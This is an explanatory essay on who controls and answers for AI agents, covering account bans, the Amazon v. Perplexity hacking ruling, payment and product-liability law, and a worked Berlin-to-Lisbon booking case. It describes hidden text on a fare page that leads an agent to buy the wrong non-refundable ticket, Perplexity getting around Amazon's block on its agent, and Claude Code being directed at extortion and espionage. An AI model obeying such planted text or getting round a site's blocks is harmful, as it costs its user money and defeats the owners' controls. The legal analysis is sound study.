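Character.AI held people's chats, not permissions to book flights for them. If an agent provider went bankrupt and was sold, its stored tokens, which let it act on users' accounts, could matter more than its chat records. An airline can't tell from a valid token that the company using it has a new owner. A traveller who didn't trust the buyer would need to disconnect the agent at the airline and every other service it used before the sale. Deleting the agent's app from a phone might leave all those permissions in place.

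A solvent company can close a product in a more orderly way. In early July 2026, Doubao announced that it would shut down users' personalised agents on 15 July, the day new Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect. Users could export their agents' information and conversations until 15 October, when Doubao would delete them (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

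### Accounts closed for misuse

The power to close accounts also protects people from agents that criminals control. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic reported that a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had directed Claude Code at about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

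Ten days is fairly quick for an investigation of this size, but it doesn't include the time before Anthropic noticed the misuse. The extortionist had already attacked at least 17 organisations. Companies also choose which successes to publish, so these cases don't show what share of misuse the companies catch.

Systems that look for abuse also catch customers who haven't harmed anyone. Anthropic's January block automatically banned some subscribers whose tools had triggered its abuse filters. Shihipar acknowledged this as an error, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic lifted all the bans it knew of. Many of the subscribers Google cut off had broken its rules by using OpenClaw, but Google evidently decided this didn't justify keeping them out. The companies' statements on restoring accounts gave no numbers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

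### Notice, reasons, appeals and ways out

| Event | Notice | Reason given | Appeal | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's January block | None | Bugs it couldn't diagnose | Anthropic reversed mistaken bans | Agent and data; API access |
| Anthropic's April change | Public announcement | Capacity | Refund on request | Agent and data; paid access |
| Google's restrictions | None, according to users | Breach of terms | By email, often without an answer | Agent and data; Gemini in a browser |
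| Apps refusing Doubao | Public list | None on the list | No formal route for users | Account, operated by hand |
| Drift's revoked tokens | Request to reconnect | "Security issue" | Not relevant | Salesforce account and records |
| Character.AI's sale | Public court process | Bankruptcy | Objections in court | Account, under a new owner |
| Doubao's agent closure | About ten days | "Product adjustment" | None reported | Exported conversations |

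Google's subscribers had the most trouble getting clear answers about their access. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, another forum thread, one subscriber wrote that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login without telling him. Another wasn't sure whether the rule against outside tools had existed when he signed up. One user asked two Google support desks for help, and each sent him to the other. Another had asked Google beforehand whether he could use OpenClaw with his subscription, and posted a transcript in which support told him he could.

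Honor of Kings players had a similar experience. One told TMTPost that customer service blamed his network or account and asked him to fill in a form. The form's list of phones didn't include his model, so he had to choose a different one.

Companies that had lost customers' tokens were also slow to explain what had happened. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention that anyone had stolen their tokens. A customer who followed it would have replaced the Salesforce token without knowing to check the stolen data for passwords. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue found its breach on 12 June and told customers directly, but published its own account only a week later, after outside security companies had begun reporting on it.

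Individual appeals seem to have mattered less than public complaints. Google restored everyone's access together, and the Honor of Kings players got back in at about the same time. One Google subscriber regained access after two weeks and couldn't tell whether writing to support had helped. But people whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to post about it, so forums probably make the appeal systems look worse than they are.

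## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for an agent's acts

The apps that refused Doubao blocked it with their own software. Amazon also went to court against Perplexity, the AI company behind the Comet browser. The case led to a US appeals ruling on whether hacking law lets a website owner shut out an agent sent by a customer. The judges decided who counts as entering a website when an agent does. They left open who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing, which still depends on older rules on contracts, payments and defective products.

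### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. When someone asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The appeals court describes this process in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), taking its clearest account of the system from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed with four other organisations. The brief explains that only the browser communicates with Amazon and that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers". Perplexity says that users' credentials stay on the users' devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*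 (2025).

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, the text a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

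Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without or beyond authorization, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon, although Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that she found it a close question. In her view, Perplexity was entering accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

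On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion rests on the word "accesses". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool and concluded that the user was the one using it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities by themselves didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

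The court also reasoned that because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability, even in civil cases. It added that Amazon's reading could have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorized access, when they had only asked for help with their shopping.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Its witnesses said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the court considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. The ruling concerns the evidence in one case and doesn't show that browser agents are safe from hidden instructions.

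Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks in one place. For a promotion, it used Facebook messages to invite its users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to new addresses and continued. The court held Power liable because, after the letter, it needed Facebook's permission as well as its users'.

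The facts in Amazon's case look much like those in *Power Ventures*, with a warning, a block, a way around the block and customers who had agreed. But the 2026 panel pointed out that the earlier judges had analysed only authorization and had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law, but a website owner now has to prove first that the agent's provider, not the customer, accessed its computers.

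Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had ignored the lower court's findings of fact and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court because the August ruling concerned only the injunction. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proved that those servers connected to its own, the question of access would be open again.

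### The same errand from a different computer

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder on Amazon. Comet sends the request from the customer's laptop. Given the same instruction and account, Muse would send it from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where Meta (2026) says it also stores the customer's credentials. A computer belonging to the agent's provider would therefore connect to Amazon, whereas Perplexity's servers did not.

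The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether, on different facts, a company could control an agent in a way that makes the company itself the one entering the website. Muse is an obvious candidate for such a finding, and so are Dots, whose browser runs in OpenAI's cloud. Someone who runs OpenClaw and a local model at home is in a stronger position than Perplexity's customers because no agent provider is involved.

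Self-custody therefore has a legal advantage that has little to do with safety. The advantage may not last, because a later court could extend the ruling to agents that run in the cloud, where the risk of turning shoppers into criminals is just as great. Mixed arrangements will also be hard to classify. Meta has announced a version of Muse whose virtual machine only the user's key can decrypt. It would still run on Meta's hardware, so a court that considered where the agent runs might reach a different result from one that considered who controls it.

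In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, the lawyer Zefang Wu objects that a test based on location will soon be of little use because agents are moving to their providers' servers. Wu would instead have courts presume that an agent doing what its user asked has the user's right to enter a website, wherever the software runs. The website owner could defeat this presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes. Agency law similarly distinguishes an employee's work for an employer from a "frolic" of the employee's own.

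Wu relies partly on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though department policy forbade using it for that purpose. Wu argues that a ban on agents likewise restricts how customers enter their accounts, not whether they may. On this view, Perplexity didn't break in even when it got around Amazon's barrier, since the customers' passwords still worked and Amazon had blocked only their choice of software. Wu acknowledges that this goes further than *Van Buren*, because the Supreme Court didn't decide whether barriers other than a login count.

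The errand test is also hard to apply to agents that serve two parties. Meta lets people opt out of having their Muse interactions used to train its models, so a purchase by someone who hasn't opted out may serve Meta as well as the customer. Wu cites a privacy case in which a vendor that recorded conversations counted as an extension of its client because it didn't use the recordings for itself. A court that applied this reasoning strictly could find that Meta was a separate visitor to Amazon whenever it trained on a shopping session. The website also never sees the user's instruction. Wu expects website owners to examine the requests that reach their servers and to get the remaining evidence through pretrial disclosure, which is slow and expensive. Location is a cruder test, but network records can often establish it.

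### What a website owner can still do

Amazon told the appeals court that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended consequences. A shop deals with returns and complaints after a bad purchase, and it can't slow down or investigate an agent it can't recognise. Amazon's spokesperson compares Muse to food delivery apps, which she says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and to online travel agencies that sell airlines' tickets. Trade associations for retailers and airlines filed briefs in the appeal, so the outcome also matters to the airline in the Lisbon errand.

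Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is reasonable, and the cloud browser behind Dots already does so. Agent companies are reluctant because Amazon would use the information to block their agents. Some of Amazon's other objections concern its own sales. For example, it complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Wu also notes that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites.

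The August opinion left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. It is debatable whether that wording covers a shopping assistant. Amazon can also use technical blocks, and on 20 September it started blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

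As that message implies, Amazon's contract is with its customers. Amazon can close the account of anyone who sends an agent in breach of the terms, although Wu found no sign in the court record that it had done this to Comet users. Losing an account with years of orders in it would be a severe penalty for such a breach. A contract claim against Perplexity is harder, because Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms. Amazon might instead argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break them, and the Ninth Circuit left such tort claims open.

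The ruling therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for users. Perplexity argued in its defense that the Assistant is merely software with no intent beyond the user's instructions. An agent provider could use the same argument against a user who wants a refund for a bad purchase.

### Whether the agent's purchase binds the user

A person who sends a human assistant to buy a ticket is bound by the purchase if the assistant had actual authority, meaning the purchase followed the person's instructions. The person is also bound if the assistant had apparent authority, meaning the person's conduct led the seller to believe the assistant was allowed to buy it. An assistant who disobeys the instructions may have to pay for the loss.

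Software doesn't fit this scheme. Wu quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A program can't owe anyone money, and if it is only the traveller's instrument, it is hard for the traveller to argue that it acted without authority.

American statutes have dealt with "electronic agents" since around 2000. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither law specifies whether an action is still attributable to the user when a stranger's hidden text prompted it.

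The uniform act lets individuals cancel some transactions made by mistake. A traveller who makes an error while dealing with an airline's automated system, and gets no chance to correct it, can withdraw by promptly notifying the airline and giving up any benefit. This would help someone who typed the wrong date on a site without a confirmation page. It probably wouldn't help the user of an agent, because the rule covers errors made by the individual, and most booking sites have a confirmation page, which the agent would have clicked through.

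Older law on mistakes is more promising if the seller knew that something was wrong. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that automated programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades, as it had done. It based this on the knowledge of the person who had programmed the winning side, who hadn't known that the other side would be mistaken. By this reasoning, an airline can keep the money for a Saturday seat it sold honestly, unless it planted the misleading text. But the programs in *Quoine* did exactly what their code prescribed, and a language model's choices are much harder to trace to what any programmer knew.

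Businesses have had to answer for their automated agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

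### Payments with a credential the customer handed over

Even if the purchase is binding, the traveller might still seek a refund from the bank. American law limits a customer's loss on bank transfers and debit card payments that someone else makes without actual authority and that bring the customer no benefit. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and usually $500 after that. Customers who ignore their statements for more than 60 days can lose more.

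These limits don't apply when the customer gave the other person the card or code. The official commentary on the rule, Regulation E, uses the example of a relative or co-worker who takes more than the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

The provider of a hosted agent is in the co-worker's position. If the agent runs on the user's laptop, nobody else has the credential, so the bank can say that the customer made the payment with their own software. The customer probably loses in both cases. The rule does protect customers from someone who obtained the credential by fraud or robbery, so the bank bears most of the loss if a thief copies the agent's bank login and empties the account. But if the thief writes a web page that persuades the agent to send the money, the customer probably bears all of it.

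Cardholders are liable for at most $50 in unauthorized credit card payments, but a payment counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who gives an agent a card and tells it to shop will have difficulty showing that the agent had no such authority.

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agent purchases that replace the card number with a token specific to one agent. The token makes it easier to prove which agent paid and within what limits. This helps in a dispute, but it doesn't make a purchase unauthorized just because it was unwise.

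Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payment company Stripe. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments* explains that the user gives the agent access to Link by OAuth, and the agent then submits a request to spend. Link issues a card number that works once, so neither Muse nor the shop sees the real one, and a thief who copied the single-use number could do little with it. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* state, "You, and not Stripe, are responsible for the purchases you make", but allow for refunds under separate terms for agents. As with deposits at Celsius, the terms may decide who bears the loss.

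Meta advertises that Link also covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns. If an agent buys shoes in the wrong size, a guaranteed return helps the buyer as much as a rule that the company is liable. But Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* are open only to US residents and apply to items and digital subscriptions from eligible merchants, which probably excludes plane tickets.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive is more favourable to customers. A payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and its records of a correct login don't necessarily prove that the customer consented. Customers bear at most 50 euros of the loss when someone misuses a stolen card or credential, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank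 might well treat pasting a password and a security code into an agent's instructions as gross negligence.

For online payments, banks must usually check two independent proofs of identity, and the customer's approval must be specific to the amount and the payee. An agent that waits for the customer to approve on a phone fits this rule well. However, the approval doesn't cover what the customer is buying. When an agent books a flight, for example, the bank can see that 400 euros is going to an airline, but not the departure date.

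The directive also lets customers claim a refund for some authorized payments that the seller initiated, for example by charging a stored card. The authorization must not have stated an exact amount, the charge must have been more than the customer could reasonably have expected, and the customer must claim within eight weeks. That could help a traveller whose agent spent 900 euros, but not one who had set a limit of 400 euros and paid 400. In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on replacement rules that include refunds for customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. Those rules don't apply yet, and that refund wouldn't cover a purchase made because of a misleading fare page.

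### Agents as products under EU law

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms.

Several of its rules suit agents. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its cybersecurity and the effects of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects introduced by later updates under its control. What it owes the victim isn't reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. If technical complexity would make a defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove, the court can presume the defect if the victim shows it is likely.

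But the directive covers only death and injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover money spent on the wrong ticket. It might cover the OpenClaw user whose agent deleted an entire inbox, if the inbox was private and restoring the emails cost money. That user would face another obstacle, because the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. The user of a self-hosted agent may therefore have no manufacturer to sue, while a subscriber to a hosted agent would have one.

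A European customer would have to rely on other law for the ticket. EU rules on digital services require a service to perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, and the provider must fix it or reduce the price if it doesn't. They leave compensation for further losses to each country. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

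### The wrong 400-euro ticket

Suppose a traveller in Berlin asks an AI agent to book a Friday flight to Lisbon for at most 400 euros. To earn a commission, a ticket reseller has planted hidden text on a fare-comparison page, claiming that all the Friday flights are full and telling agents to buy a non-refundable Saturday seat for 400 euros. The agent buys the seat. The flight is real and the airline knew nothing about the text, but the traveller has no use for a Saturday flight.

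The reseller ought to pay, since it deceived the agent to make money. But to recover 400 euros, the traveller would have to find the text before it disappears, prove who wrote it and perhaps sue in another country. The airline will usually refund the airport taxes. It doesn't have to refund the fare, because the EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases excludes passenger transport. The table shows who would probably bear the rest of the loss if the reseller can't be found. It is based on the general rules above, as there appears to be no ruling on such a case.

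| Arrangement | What the records show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User-held key, agent at home | A valid payment from the traveller's own device | Traveller |
| Platform-held card, traveller approved the purchase | The approval, in the provider's log | Traveller, unless the provider refunds it voluntarily |
| Platform-held card, agent didn't ask | A purchase that broke the instructions | Uncertain, with the agent provider most exposed |
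| Signed intent that names Friday | A ticket outside the signed limits | Airline or payment company |
| Signed intent that names no day | A ticket within the signed limits | Traveller |
| Signed cart that shows Saturday | The traveller's signature on the wrong ticket | Traveller |

A traveller who holds the key has the most control over the agent but the weakest legal position. The bank received a valid payment for an amount within the limit. No company hosts the agent, and the supplier of a hosted model can object that it only answered requests from software it didn't choose. The traveller's logs may prove what happened, but the other side can object that the traveller could have edited them.

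If a platform holds the card, the traveller can also complain to the platform, though it may not have to pay. Muse asks before it buys, so a traveller who approved a screen showing "Saturday" has in effect confirmed the ticket. If the agent bought it without asking, the traveller can argue that the service didn't perform as promised. The provider would reply that it had warned users about hidden instructions. It might still refund the 400 euros to keep a subscriber, and a bank has less reason to do that.

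A signed mandate helps the traveller only if it contains the detail that went wrong. An airline that receives a signed intent for Friday and sells a Saturday ticket can't easily say it didn't know what the buyer wanted. That knowledge was missing in *Quoine*. If the intent mentions only the route and the price, it proves that the agent stayed within its limits. The signed cart is the hardest of the three to tamper with and to dispute. Mandates therefore make the outcome more predictable, but not generally better for the traveller.

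### Whether liability should follow custody

It seems fair that whoever controls an agent's authority should pay when the agent misuses it, partly because that party can take precautions. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a year at 400 euros each, and hidden text spoils one in 5,000, so users lose 80,000 euros a year. A check that costs the provider 30,000 euros would prevent three quarters of these losses, or 60,000 euros, so it is worth building. The provider will build it if it has to pay for the losses, but if the 200 victims bear them, it saves 30,000 euros by doing nothing.

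Current terms often separate custody from liability. Stripe issues the card that Muse uses and makes the user responsible for the purchases. A provider with custody but no liability still risks harm to its reputation, but users may not notice when a web page misleads their agent, in which case the provider's reputation doesn't suffer.

The argument works less well for self-custody. A traveller who hosts an agent and makes ten purchases a year would lose an average of 80 cents annually to hidden text. Nobody would spend an evening setting up a check to save that, even though the rare victim loses 400 euros. Making these users liable is simple, and there may be nobody else to hold responsible, but it will prevent few losses. A bank or a software developer could build the check once for everyone.

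Payment cards show that separating liability from custody can be useful. The customer carries the card, but American law puts most of the loss from theft on the bank because the bank can see patterns across millions of payments. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that this had worked. American banks had to refund disputed cash withdrawals unless they could prove the customer wrong. British banks could often blame the customer, so they had less reason to look for faults in their own systems. The American banks suffered less fraud, even though they may have spent less on security.

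Because different parties can hold different powers over an agent, it makes more sense to assign each loss to whoever held the power that failed. A traveller who gives an agent an unlimited card has granted too much authority and should bear the loss. The booking site should bear it if the site accepts a payment above a signed limit, and the provider should bear it if its agent keeps buying after the traveller has revoked permission. Regulation E already treats revocation this way. The loss passes from the customer to the bank once the customer has told the bank to stop accepting someone's transfers.

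This approach could go wrong if a provider that is liable for bad purchases protects itself by asking the user to approve each one and treating the click as consent. Most people in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous request, so shifting liability this way would put the loss on the party least likely to prevent it. A court could consider how clearly the screen showed what was unusual about the purchase. A screen that displays "Saturday, not Friday as you asked" would justify putting more of the loss on the traveller than one that displays "Confirm booking?".

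Strict liability for providers would also reduce users' control over their agents. A company that pays for every mistake has good reason to refuse to deal with unfamiliar shops, forbid users from changing the agent's limits and close the accounts of people whose agents often make mistakes. It would have little reason to let users move the agent to their own machines. Certified delegation could weaken these incentives if providers that met the standard faced lower liability, but victims would then bear more of the remaining losses.

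These arrangements do little for people outside the contract. If the traveller's agent forwards a friend's message about her operation to a stranger, the friend has accepted no terms and has no payment to dispute. She could try to claim against the traveller, who may have been careless in giving the agent access to the chat. If the traveller hosts the agent alone, the friend may have no one else to claim against, and the traveller may not have the money to compensate her.
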